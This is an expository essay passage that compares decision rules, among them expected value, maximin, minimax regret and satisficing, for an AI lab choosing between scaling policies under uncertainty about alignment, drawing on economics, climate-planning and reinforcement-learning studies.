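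Under many assumptions, Bostrom prefers to develop the system quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. He expects safety to improve fastest at that stage, because researchers would have the real system to study. Gan gives a reason to pause earlier. In Gan's model, development at full speed takes 18 months to produce AI that outperforms experts, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Pausing for a year at the start adds a risk of less than 2%, because the models are still weak, and the knowledge gained protects everyone later. However, Gan's main scenario assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. An early pause would help less if Bostrom is right that safety improves fastest once the system exists.

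In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objected that Bostrom's calculation ignores future generations and most of what living people want, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a gamble. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, and said he wouldn't endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth but thought it worth working out as one part of a more complicated ethics.

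The critics are right that the 97% follows mostly from what Bostrom chose to count. By the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, since 3 × 1,400 years is more than 100 × 40 years. In Jones's models, a 10% chance of extinction is also equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people would not see the two as equivalent.

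Expected value can also be used to set a safety budget. In the baseline case of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If each life is valued at $10 million, a standard American figure, and future generations are given no weight, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year. Across ten million simulations with the uncertain inputs drawn at random, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was tiny or the spending did little good.

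That 8.1% is the average of the budgets that would be best if the planner already knew each simulation's inputs. A planner who must commit beforehand should test each budget across all the simulations and pick the one with the best average outcome, which may not be 8.1%. A lab can make the same mistake if it finds the best policy for each scenario and then looks for a compromise between them.

All of these calculations assume a planner who decides for everyone, but a firm's incentives can be quite different from the planner's. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them.

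### Probabilities without evidence

The most common complaint about the rule is that it turns guesses into precise-looking advice, as Jones's made-up risks illustrate. Savage himself doubted how far his theory reached. He thought it suited "small worlds", in which a person can foresee the possible outcomes of each action, and people can hardly do that for the arrival of superintelligence.

Danial Lashkari, discussing Jones's spending paper, praised it for tackling a life-and-death question despite huge uncertainty about the inputs, and urged economists not to abandon important problems because they lack data. A stronger reply is that the lab only needs to know which side of a switching point a probability falls on. If it can defend the claim that the probability of Hard is below 39%, it doesn't have to defend an estimate of 15%.

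This reply works when all the serious estimates fall on the same side of the switching point. When they fall on both sides, the lab can average them and act on the result, but the average may depend mostly on which experts the lab asked. Some decision theorists would keep the whole range of probabilities instead.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when a lab's estimates are unbiased, the estimate for the policy it picks will tend to be too high, because the lab picks the policy with the highest estimate. Suppose three policies are each truly worth 60, and an analyst's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is seven in eight, so the highest estimate will average 67.5. The lab should therefore expect the policy it picks to fall 7.5 points short of its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named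 this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis, and to move it further where the evidence is weaker. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and start from the same expectation, the ranking stays the same, but otherwise it can change. Suppose the lab expected any policy of this kind to score about 55. It trusts its analysis of Strict, so it keeps 90% of the gap between that estimate and 55. For Trigger it keeps only 40%, because it doubts that its tests will catch as many failures as it assumed. Trigger falls from 73.5 to 62.4 and Strict from 63.75 to 62.9, which puts Strict just ahead.

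So the curse is a reason to correct the estimates before maximising, which is consistent with the rule. The correction also requires the lab to judge how far to trust each estimate. The curse is worse when a lab compares many policies, because a longer list makes it more likely that at least one policy is greatly overestimated.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

The rule can also let a very unlikely scenario determine the whole decision. Suppose an analyst adds a scenario with a probability of 0.001% in which only Halt saves trillions of future lives, and scores that outcome at 100 million points. This adds 1,000 points to Halt's expected value, and the other three columns no longer matter. Another analyst could invent a similarly unlikely scenario in which only rapid progress saves those lives. The lab's policy would then depend on which of the two invented scenarios seemed slightly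 more likely.

Some arguments about extinction do have this feature. Haggstrom quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point at no less than a hundred times the value of a million human lives. A ceiling on utility prevents stakes from growing without limit, and Peter Fishburn showed that Savage's full set of axioms requires one. Without a ceiling, Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing. The drawback of a ceiling is that, close to it, saving another billion lives adds almost no utility.

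The case for AI safety seldom depends on such extreme numbers. A 5% chance of catastrophe is larger than many risks that governments already pay to reduce. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They reject appeals to the far future as a basis for democratic policy because these would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also finds, without assuming astronomical stakes, that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A lab can use these moderate figures and treat any result that depends on a one-in-a-million scenario as a sign that its model is unreliable.

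### Estimates from people with something to gain

The people best placed to estimate Hard's probability often work for the lab that would lose money if it were high. Suppose the honest estimate is 45%, with Easy and Intermediate still in the ratio 10:7. Strict's expected value is then 2.5 points higher than Trigger's. If the lab persuades itself that the figure is 35%, Trigger comes out ahead. The evidence is vague enough to support either number, so this can happen without anyone lying, and no outsider can prove that 35% is wrong.

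Lab leaders may press ahead for reasons other than money. Haggstrom worries that Dario Amodei would find support for doing so in Bostrom's paper, and thinks glory and ambition probably motivate Amodei more than profit does. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. A lab's leaders could therefore be sincere about the risk and still choose to move sooner than is good for everyone else.

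Other rules don't remove this temptation, since a lab with a stake in the result can also leave out an awkward scenario or set a low standard for what counts as acceptable. The lab can make it harder to bias its estimates if it publishes its scores and switching points before it knows which policy will be profitable, and records every later change. It can also let someone else make the estimate. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal for a monthly risk cap, which Gan models, third-party assessors make the judgement. This protects against bias from ambition as well as greed, as long as the lab doesn't choose the assessors.

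## Choosing by the worst case and by regret

A lab that distrusts its own probability estimates, or expects outsiders to distrust them, can choose from the table without them. The two best-known rules for this are Abraham Wald's maximin (1950) and Leonard Savage's minimax regret (1951).

Under maximin, the lab picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which is the policy c with the largest value of

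min over s of w(c, s).

The lowest scores in the running example are 0 for Proceed, 15 for Trigger, 40 for Strict and 20 for Halt, so the lab should adopt Strict. That holds whether the lab thinks Hard is 2% or 60% likely.

For minimax regret, the lab first works out the regret in every cell,

R(c, s) = [max over d of w(d, s)] − w(c, s),

where d runs over all the policies on its list. It then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the board has ruled out Halt, so that the best available scores are 100, 75 and 40. Putting Halt back on the list raises the best score in Hard to 60. The table gives the regrets both ways.

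| Policy | Easy | Intermediate | Hard, without Halt | Hard, with Halt | Largest regret without Halt | Largest regret with Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 35 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Trigger | 10 | 0 | 25 | 45 | **25** | 45 |
| Strict | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 | **30** |
| Halt | 80 | 45 | – | 0 | – | 80 |

Adding Halt to the options changes the winner from Trigger to Strict, even though Halt itself comes last by a wide margin. Halt has the best result in Hard, which adds 20 points to every other policy's regret there. Trigger's largest regret was already in Hard, so it rises by 20 points. Strict's largest regret is in Easy, so it stays at 30.

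### Options that matter without being chosen

If the lab chooses by regret, its choice between two policies can depend on whether a third, which nobody wants, is also available. Most people would expect the third policy to make no difference, a property decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected value and maximin have this property because a policy's score under either depends only on its own row. A policy's regret depends on the other rows too. If the lab compares only Trigger and Strict, their largest regrets are 25 and 20, so it chooses Strict. Adding Proceed changes the choice to Trigger, and then adding Halt changes it back to Strict.

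This gives whoever writes the list a good deal of power. If a board using minimax regret rules out a halt, its choice switches from Strict to Trigger, though it may believe it has only excluded an extreme. Someone who wants Strict can add a policy that scores above 45 in Hard, even if that policy scores zero everywhere else. The lab also has to judge how well a halt would work, even if it would never order one. If Halt scored only 44 in Hard, perhaps because rivals carried on, Trigger's largest regret would be 29 and it would win.

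Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, proved that if a policy is the sole best in at least one scenario, someone can make it win by adding an invented option that does extremely well in that scenario and badly in all the others. They were thinking of firms that propose projects to an electricity grid operator and might submit one just to help another. A scale that stops at 100 limits this effect, and no option added to the running example could make Proceed win. They also suggest measuring regret from the median option in each scenario instead of the best, since one extreme option moves the median less. This doesn't help in the running example, where Strict still wins with Halt on the list and Trigger still wins without it.

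Comparing policies two at a time by their largest regret can produce a cycle. Suppose that across three scenarios policy A scores 20, 10 and 0, policy B scores 0, 20 and 10, and policy C scores 10, 0 and 20. A beats B because A's largest regret is 10 and B's is 20. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin.

Adding an option that is never the sole best in any scenario leaves the regrets of the others unchanged, because it doesn't raise the best result available in any scenario. The secretive version of Strict is an example. Adding an inferior option can still change people's choices, though. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, describe an experiment in which 36% of people preferred a good pen to $6 in cash. When the experimenters also offered a second group an ugly pen, 46% took the good pen, though hardly anyone wanted the ugly one. A board that compares policies by instinct could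 be swayed in the same way, whereas minimax regret would give it the same answer with or without the inferior option.

A scaling policy combines several commitments, and both minimax regret and maximin can recommend each commitment alone but not all of them together. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner considers two identical projects. Each costs 3 in one scenario and avoids a loss of 4 in the other. Minimax regret recommends either project alone, because the largest regret is 3 with it and 4 without it. When the projects are considered together, the largest regrets are 8 for neither, 4 for one and 6 for both, so the rule recommends exactly one. Maximin gives the same results. A lab using either rule would therefore adopt two such safeguards if it considered them one at a time, but only one if it considered them together. Expected value doesn't have this problem as long as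 the costs simply add up.

As a precaution, the lab should apply the rule to several reasonable lists and publish the results. If the same policy wins on all of them, the choice among those lists doesn't matter. If the winner changes, as it does here, the lab has to defend its list as carefully as a lab using expected value would have to defend its probabilities.

### A scenario in which nothing helps much

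The example has so far left out Unsolvable, where Proceed and Trigger score 0, Strict 2 and Halt 10. Every policy has its worst outcome there, so adding it changes the maximin choice to Halt. Compared with Strict, Halt gains 8 points in Unsolvable and 20 in Hard, but loses 50 in Easy and 35 in Intermediate. Maximin counts only the 8-point gain, because it ignores every outcome except each policy's worst.

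Minimax regret still selects Strict. The regrets in Unsolvable are 10, 10, 8 and 0, all smaller than the largest regret each policy has elsewhere. Nothing the lab does makes much difference in that scenario, so it has little to regret. How much a scenario affects this rule depends on how much the choice of policy matters there, rather than on how terrible the scenario is. That seems the better test for a lab deciding what to promise, because a promise shouldn't be judged by a disaster it would do almost nothing to prevent.

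Anderson and Zachary compared maximin and minimax regret on random tables with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where every cost was a random number between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin, 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.325 when minimising the expected cost. In these small problems, minimax regret did almost as well as minimising the expected cost, even though it ignores the probabilities.

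Neither rule uses much of the table, though. The lab could delete the Intermediate column from the running example without changing any policy's lowest score or largest regret. Yet the lab gave Intermediate a 35% probability, and it is the only scenario where the lab's tests catch dangerous failures in time.

The same thing happened on a larger scale to the British electricity planners who arrived at 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme of the planners' 19 scenarios alone determined that figure. All five of the planners' main scenarios could have changed without affecting it, so long as none became more extreme than those two. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts raised concerns about how extreme the two scenarios were. Planners who adopt the rule to avoid arguing about probabilities may still disagree about which extreme scenarios to include.

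### What each rule gives up

The axioms of Milnor, which Puppe and Schlag later revised, show which principles each rule satisfies and which it violates. Both rules satisfy six basic conditions:

- They rank all the policies on a given list, without cycles.
- A policy that does better in every scenario ranks higher.
- Changing the names of policies or scenarios makes no difference.
- Tiny changes in the scores don't abruptly reverse a clear preference.
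- Duplicating a column makes no difference.
- A coin toss between two equally good policies is at least as good as either one.

Anyone who accepts the third and fifth conditions has already agreed not to use probabilities, because if Easy is more likely than Hard, swapping their names should make a difference.

Unlike minimax regret, maximin satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives but violates an axiom that Puppe and Schlag call Independence, under which a risk that the decision maker can't influence should not affect the choice.

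Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government takes over the lab and applies its own policy, which scores 100, 80 and 20 in the three original scenarios. Averaging the scores with and without a takeover gives Strict a lowest score of 30 and Halt a lowest score of 40. Under maximin, the lab should therefore switch from Strict to Halt, even though its choice has no effect on how a takeover turns out. Under minimax regret, the lab should still choose Strict, because the possibility of a takeover halves every regret and leaves their order unchanged.

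Minimax regret satisfies Independence but not independence of irrelevant alternatives, although it still satisfies the latter for added options that are never the sole best in any scenario. Puppe and Schlag proved that maximin is the only rule that satisfies the six conditions together with independence of irrelevant alternatives and a weak form of Independence. Since maximin fails the full form of Independence, no rule satisfies all six conditions and both full independence conditions.

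A cleverer definition of regret can't get round this either. Anderson and Zachary proved that any rule that combines regrets smoothly, and doesn't depend on irrelevant alternatives, amounts to maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. The economist Jörg Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) treats dependence on irrelevant alternatives as a sign of ambiguity. On this view, if adding an unwanted option changes people's choices, that is evidence that they don't have definite probabilities in mind. Stoye's axioms describe what a person chooses from each possible list of options, because no fixed ranking could describe those choices. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example. A player with four actions is indifferent between three of them, but when one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the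 other. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) extends Stoye's approach to choices that people make after seeing data.

Symmetry between scenarios is an optional part of the theory. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that Stoye's other axioms also allow versions of regret that use probabilities, and that adding symmetry leaves only the version that doesn't. A lab that wants to choose by regret but knows something about how likely each scenario is could therefore drop symmetry and keep most of the rest.

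Puppe and Schlag also weaken the case for maximin in the example with Unsolvable. The proof that singles out maximin requires the possible scores in different scenarios to overlap. If every outcome in the bad scenarios is worse than every outcome in the good ones, a rule that ignores the bad scenarios and applies maximin to the good ones can also satisfy Milnor's axioms. A lab that accepts the axioms may therefore not have to base its choice entirely on a hopeless scenario.

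Which violation is worse depends on the lab. Minimax regret is more dangerous if the lab controls its own list of options and wants a particular answer, while maximin is more dangerous if the lab can't say with any confidence how bad one scenario is compared with another.

### Succeeding wherever success is possible

Some of the best evidence for minimax regret comes from reinforcement learning, in which a computer agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers usually train such an agent in many simulated environments and have to choose which ones. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that this resembles choosing a policy without knowing the scenario. Sampling environments at random corresponds to giving every scenario equal weight, while always giving the agent the environment where it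 does worst corresponds to maximin.

They trained agents to find their way through mazes. Random mazes had too little structure to teach the agent much. A second program that built mazes to make the agent fail was rewarded for walling off the goal completely, and the agent learned little from a maze that nobody could solve. The team's alternative added a second agent and rewarded the maze-builder for the gap between the two agents' scores. An impossible maze earned no reward because both agents failed, so the builder did best with mazes that were hard but solvable. Agents trained this way could solve complex new mazes that agents trained by the other two methods could not. An impossible maze is much like Unsolvable, where maximin led the lab to Halt.

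Dennis and colleagues also proved that, under three conditions, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible:

- Every outcome counts as either a success or a failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of scores within either group.
- At least one policy succeeds in every scenario where any policy can.

The policy in the third condition always has a regret smaller than the gap, because it falls short of the best result by at most the range within one group. A policy that fails where success was possible has a regret at least as large as the gap. So the policy with the smallest maximum regret can't be one that fails in this way.

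The other rules don't have this guarantee. Suppose one policy scores 0 in both of two scenarios, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin picks the policy that scores 0, giving up a certain success in the first scenario to avoid losing one point in the second. For expected value, the paper compares a policy that scores 75 in each of five scenarios with five gambles, each of which scores 0 in a different scenario and 100 in the other four. If 75 counts as a success, the first policy always succeeds. But whatever probabilities the scenarios have, at least one gamble has an expected value of 80 or more, so maximizing expected value means choosing a gamble.

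The guarantee doesn't cover the running example. If success means a score of at least 40, Strict succeeds in all three original scenarios. But the second condition fails, because successes range from 40 to 100 while the best failure, Halt's 30 in Intermediate, is only 10 points below the worst success. If Halt is excluded, minimax regret selects Trigger, which fails in Hard with a score of 15. The theorem fits a lab that cares enormously about the difference between survival and catastrophe and comparatively little about anything else.

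*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applied the idea to a problem in alignment. An agent that always finds cheese in the corner of a maze during training may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese, because both goals lead to the same behaviour until the cheese is somewhere else. The experiment varied how often the training mazes had cheese away from the corner. The regret-based methods still taught the agent to go to the cheese when only 1% of mazes did, while random sampling failed at that level. They succeeded mostly by finding those mazes and using them more often. In one of the other environments, one method did not pick out the cases that distinguished the goals more often than chance. These agents could practise many times, so the results only indirectly support using the rule for a decision a lab may make only once.

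### Emissions cuts across 100 models

In a climate study, Rennels and colleagues used minimax regret to choose among 100 emissions policies, which they tested under 100 climate-economy models. The models combined five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. The policy selected by minimax regret reached net-zero emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidates got there later, and 30% only after 2100.

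Under the winning policy, peak warming averaged 2.2°C and ranged from 1.8 to 2.6°C depending on the model. Across all 10,000 combinations of policy and model, it averaged 2.6°C and reached as high as 5°C. The policy therefore reduced peak warming modestly on average and by much more in the worst cases.

The rule favoured fast cuts because emitting too much carbon caused far more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regret from emitting too much was about fifteen times the largest from emitting too little. The worst cases came mainly from one of the five damage estimates, in which warming slows economic growth year after year rather than taking a share of each year's output.

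Readers should be a little cautious about this result. Rennels and colleagues used five quite different accounts of how warming could cause harm, but their two versions of the cost of cutting emissions came from the same model and differed mainly in when the world could start removing more carbon than it emits. They acknowledge that few suitable cost models were available. A model in which rapid cuts were ruinously expensive would have raised the largest regret of the fast policies, and a slower policy might then have come out best. The analysis also didn't let policies change as people learned more.

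Minimax regret doesn't always favor caution. In the running example, halting needlessly has the largest regret, at 80 points, compared with 60 for proceeding in Hard. The rule would choose Halt if the other three policies all scored below −20 in Hard, because each would then have a regret above 80. Someone who thinks that even a full safety argument would probably end in extinction in Hard should score all three that low.

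### Sunstein's case for avoiding the worst

Knightian uncertainty is a form of deep uncertainty in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) argues that regulators sometimes face it and that AI may be an example. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Treating all the possibilities as equally likely would be just as arbitrary as any other assumption.

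The argument for maximin in such cases goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which option A brings either $100 or getting shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take B if they had no idea of the odds. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, because otherwise any imagined threat could decide the choice.

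Sunstein accepts the logic but doubts that the second condition often holds in policy disputes. Eliminating the worst cases from AI, for example, would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. If the condition did hold, the rule would be almost trivial, since everyone would avoid a catastrophe if they lost nothing by doing so. A society that followed maximin everywhere could also ruin itself by spending all it had on preventing a few catastrophes of unknown probability, leaving nothing for serious harms that were 90% likely.

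So Sunstein proposes a rough cost-benefit test of when to use maximin, which weighs how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes against how much we lose by avoiding it. The test doesn't need probabilities, but it does need some idea of the size of the gains and losses. By this test, there is a fair case for Strict over Trigger in the running example, because Strict raises the worst score from 15 to 40 and loses 20 points in Easy and 10 in Intermediate. Once Unsolvable is on the list, the case for Halt is much weaker, because the worst score rises by only 8 points and the losses are 50 and 35. The test therefore keeps maximin where it is most attractive, except that it no longer applies when the sacrifice would be absurd. It relies on differences between policies within each scenario, which is much the same thing that regret measures.

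### Is this too much fear of the unknown?

Economists objected to Rawls that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. In Sunstein's example, one option brings great wealth with a probability of 99.9999% and a terrible outcome otherwise, while the other is certain to bring something bad but not quite as terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second. A related objection is that maximin requires extreme aversion to ambiguity, or dislike of options whose odds are unknown. A lab that uses maximin acts as if the least favourable probabilities for each policy were the true ones. Minimax regret faces a similar objection, because one improbable scenario with a large regret can decide the result.

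In the running example, if Easy is 90% likely and Hard only 2%, Proceed has an expected value of 93.2 and Strict has 69.0. Both rules still select Strict when all four policies are on the list, which gives an expected value about 24 points lower than Proceed's.

Sunstein replies that the objection relies on probabilities that the chooser is assumed not to have. Nobody thinks maximin is wise when the chance of disaster is known to be one in a million. Milton Friedman and others have denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein agrees that choices can be read this way, but says the same is true of his two Labradors when they decide whether to worry about a strange noise. An implied probability may have no evidence behind it, so a lab that picks Trigger has not shown that Hard is less than 39% likely.

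That reply is sound but applies to few real cases. Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation and that officials can usually give at least a range. Labs can too. Some forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and others at 50%, but hardly any put it at one in a million, and a lab that uses plain maximin ignores that information. Restricting the rule to realistic threats, as Gardiner suggests, already requires a judgement about probability. Some theorists go further and apply maximin only to the range of probabilities they consider credible.

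A lab may also reach the same policy without such extreme aversion to risk. Suppose it keeps its original probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15% but measures utility by u(z) = 1 − e^(−kz), where z is the score and a larger k means more aversion to risk. Anderson and Zachary use this formula to show that maximin is the limit as k goes to infinity. In the running example, Strict has higher expected utility than Trigger once k exceeds about 0.026. At that point the lab would regard an even chance of 0 or 100 as no better than a certain 24. Such a lab is cautious, but its aversion is far from infinite, and it would still respond to evidence that Hard was very unlikely.

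Sunstein would accept strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more is imprudent, and would not much mind if some of them proved unnecessary. But he doesn't think a sensible society would always use maximin. He cites experiments in which people had to choose a principle for dividing goods and services. Most preferred the highest average with a decent minimum for everyone, and rejected both the highest average alone and the rule of doing the best for whoever is worst off.

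## Choosing a policy that is good enough in every scenario

A lab that satisfices starts from a minimum standard, its floor, and looks for a policy that reaches it.

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Traditional economics assumed an "economic man" who knows nearly everything relevant to a choice, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Simon doubted that real people or firms are like this. Someone selling a house might set $15,000 as the lowest acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it, without finding out what every buyer in town would pay. Simon soon named this behaviour satisficing.

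In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) distinguish several current meanings of "satisficing". For Simon, it was mainly a way to save effort while searching. A lab satisfices in this sense if it drafts one policy at a time and adopts the first that reaches its floor. With a floor of 15, a lab that began with Proceed and tried stricter policies in turn would adopt Trigger without considering Strict, while a lab that began with Halt would adopt Halt.

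The philosopher Michael Slote used "satisficing" for a standard of right choice. On his view, someone selling a house may take a large sum even if a higher price is available for no extra effort, because the large sum is already enough. Many people find this view hard to accept.

Robust satisficing requires a policy to reach the floor however hard alignment proves. The lab already has all its policies in front of it, so the rule doesn't save any search effort, and the lab can still prefer more value to less. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the floor as a necessary condition and using other criteria to choose among the policies that meet it. Otherwise the rule could permit a dominated policy. For example, the secretive version of Strict reaches a floor of 30 in all three scenarios, but the lab has no reason to choose it because ordinary Strict is at least as good in each one.

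### Raising the floor

In the running example, the lowest scores are 0 for Proceed, 15 for Trigger, 40 for Strict and 20 for Halt. The table shows which policies pass as the lab raises its floor. The last column shows which of these the lab would choose using its original probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%.

| Floor | Policies that pass in all three scenarios | Highest expected value among them |
|---|---|---|
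| 1 to 15 | Trigger, Strict, Halt | Trigger, 73.5 |
| 16 to 20 | Strict, Halt | Strict, 63.75 |
| 21 to 40 | Strict | Strict, 63.75 |
| Above 40 | None | – |

The highest floor any policy can meet is 40, the best worst-case score. A lab that keeps raising its floor until one policy is left therefore always ends up with the maximin choice. Satisficing differs from maximin only if the lab stops earlier, and then it needs another criterion, such as expected value, to choose among the remaining policies.

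Raising the floor from 15 to 16 lowers the lab's expected value by 9.75 points, because the lab has to give up Trigger. The size of the loss depends on how likely the lab thinks each scenario is. If it thinks Easy is 90% likely and Hard only 2%, then without a floor it would choose Proceed, for an expected value of 93.2. A floor of 15 lowers that to 87.3, and a floor of 30 lowers it to 69. A lab can use these figures to decide whether the extra protection is worth the loss, but it should trust them less if it doubts the probabilities used to calculate them.

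Small scoring errors matter mostly when a score is near the floor. With a floor of 16, the lab rejects Trigger for falling one point short in Hard, though nobody can score that scenario to the nearest point. Analysts should therefore spend most of their time on the scores close to the floor. The rule also ignores how far a policy scores above the floor. With a floor of 41, a policy that scored 41 in every scenario would pass and Strict would fail, though Strict scores 29 points more in Easy, 24 more in Intermediate and only one less in Hard.

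### When no policy passes

Suppose the lab sets a floor of 35, which only Strict reaches, and then adds the Unsolvable scenario. Strict scores 2 there and Halt scores 10, so no policy meets the floor in every scenario.

In more serious models too, there can be no policy that is good enough in every scenario. In Gan's simulations, the best of the six rules for slowing development still leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe if safety research is a quarter as productive as in the base version, so none of the six would satisfy a lab that wanted the risk below 50% under every assumption. A delay of more than a year might do better, so a lab in this position should look for new policies before it changes its standard.

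If it can't find any, it could lower the floor. In the running example, no policy passes until the floor falls to 10, and then only Halt does. Lowering the standard leads the lab to its most drastic option, which scores 50 points less than Strict in Easy. The lab has also declared a score of 10 acceptable in Easy, where it could have had 100.

A lower floor for Unsolvable alone would avoid this. The lab could set it by regret, so that a policy passes if it scores within, say, 30 points of the best available policy in each scenario. Only Strict passes this test in all four scenarios. But the lab would then be calling a score of 2 satisfactory because no policy on its list could do much better.

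The lab could also reasonably drop Unsolvable, since the choice of policy makes little difference there. But if the lab may drop any scenario its policies fail, it can pass any test. If it dropped Hard as well, for example, Trigger would reach a floor of 75. Dropping Unsolvable also changes what the lab can honestly promise, from an acceptable outcome to an acceptable outcome if alignment is possible.

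The lab could also count the scenarios in which each policy reaches 35. Strict passes in three, Proceed and Trigger in two each, and Halt in one. Strict ranks first however the lab weights the scenarios, because it passes in every scenario where any other policy passes.

The count is less reliable when the policies pass in different scenarios. With a floor of 60, Trigger and Strict both pass in Easy and Intermediate, while Halt passes only in Hard. If the lab split Hard into three columns, Halt would pass in all three and have the highest count. Equal weights have the same problem.

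Keeping the floor at 35 and adopting Strict seems the most honest of these choices, as long as the lab says plainly that Strict fails if alignment is impossible. The public then learns that no policy on the list is safe in that scenario, which it wouldn't learn from a lower floor or a shorter list of scenarios.

### Testing policies in many futures

Robust Decision Making, the method Lempert uses, turns the search for a good enough policy into a routine. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, originally developed it. The steps are:

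1. The people responsible for the decision set out their goals, their possible policies and the main uncertainties. Analysts build a model that connects them.
2. The analysts run each policy through the model in many futures and look for the conditions in which it fails, as in the Sacramento example.
3. They compare what the policies give up and gain under those conditions.
4. They revise the policies, or invent new ones, and run the tests again.

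Mogensen and Thorstad describe a climate policy study in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies and both together. Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm to select 1,611 sets of assumptions from a range far too large to test in full. They found that using both policies could work better than the tax alone if, for example, businesses differed in what they wanted from new technology and could learn about it by adopting it. After reaching conclusions like this, analysts also search the wider range for futures that would overturn them, and repeat the analysis if they find any.

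Analysts looking for a policy that is good enough in every scenario often start with a policy and ask what would make it fail, whereas a conventional planner starts by forecasting the future. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) gives a simplified example about the reservoirs that supply Boston. The city wants at least a 95% chance of meeting all its demand for water in any given year. Analysts work backwards from that requirement to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the existing reservoirs would fall short. They can then sort every future climate into "Too Dry" or "Wet Enough", and ask climate scientists only how likely a "Too Dry" climate is.

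That is much easier than asking for a detailed forecast, but it loses information. "Too Dry" includes both years in which the reservoirs just miss the target and years in which the taps run dry. The boundary also applies only to the existing reservoirs, and a different plan might fail under other conditions.

A lab could examine Trigger in the same way. Suppose Trigger's score rises in a straight line from 15, when the lab's tests catch none of the dangerous failures, to 75, when they catch all of them. Trigger then reaches a floor of 40 if the tests catch at least 42%. The lab's experts only have to judge whether the tests will catch that many, instead of agreeing on how hard alignment is in general. They can gather some evidence by planting known faults in models and seeing how many the testers find. If they conclude that the tests will catch too few, the lab can add another kind of inspection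 and reassess.

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes a real use of this approach in Southern California. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency planned to raise its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water more than sixfold by 2025. The agency was confident the plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but it hadn't considered climate change.

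The researchers combined projections from 21 climate models, which suggested that winter rainfall might rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. They then tested the plan in 200 scenarios with declining rainfall and different assumptions about groundwater, imported water, urban growth and costs. They set a limit of $3.75 billion on the total cost over 35 years, including the cost of shortages. That was within 20% of what the agency expected to pay if all its assumptions were right.

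The plan exceeded the limit in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. High costs were likely when rainfall fell sharply, climate change greatly reduced imported water, and less water than expected seeped into the local groundwater basin. The agency could remove almost all of these failures by adopting every improvement on its list at once. It could instead keep the original plan, watch its reserves, and capture more storm water and use water more efficiently whenever their five-year average fell too low. That alone reduced failures to about 30.

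The 120 failures don't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because the team left out futures in which rainfall increased and did not treat the other 200 as equally likely. The agency expected local supplies to cost less than imported water, so acting early would save money as well as reduce the danger. The main drawbacks were the staff time and political effort required. By contrast, an AI lab that moved from Trigger to Strict would do worse in Easy and Intermediate.

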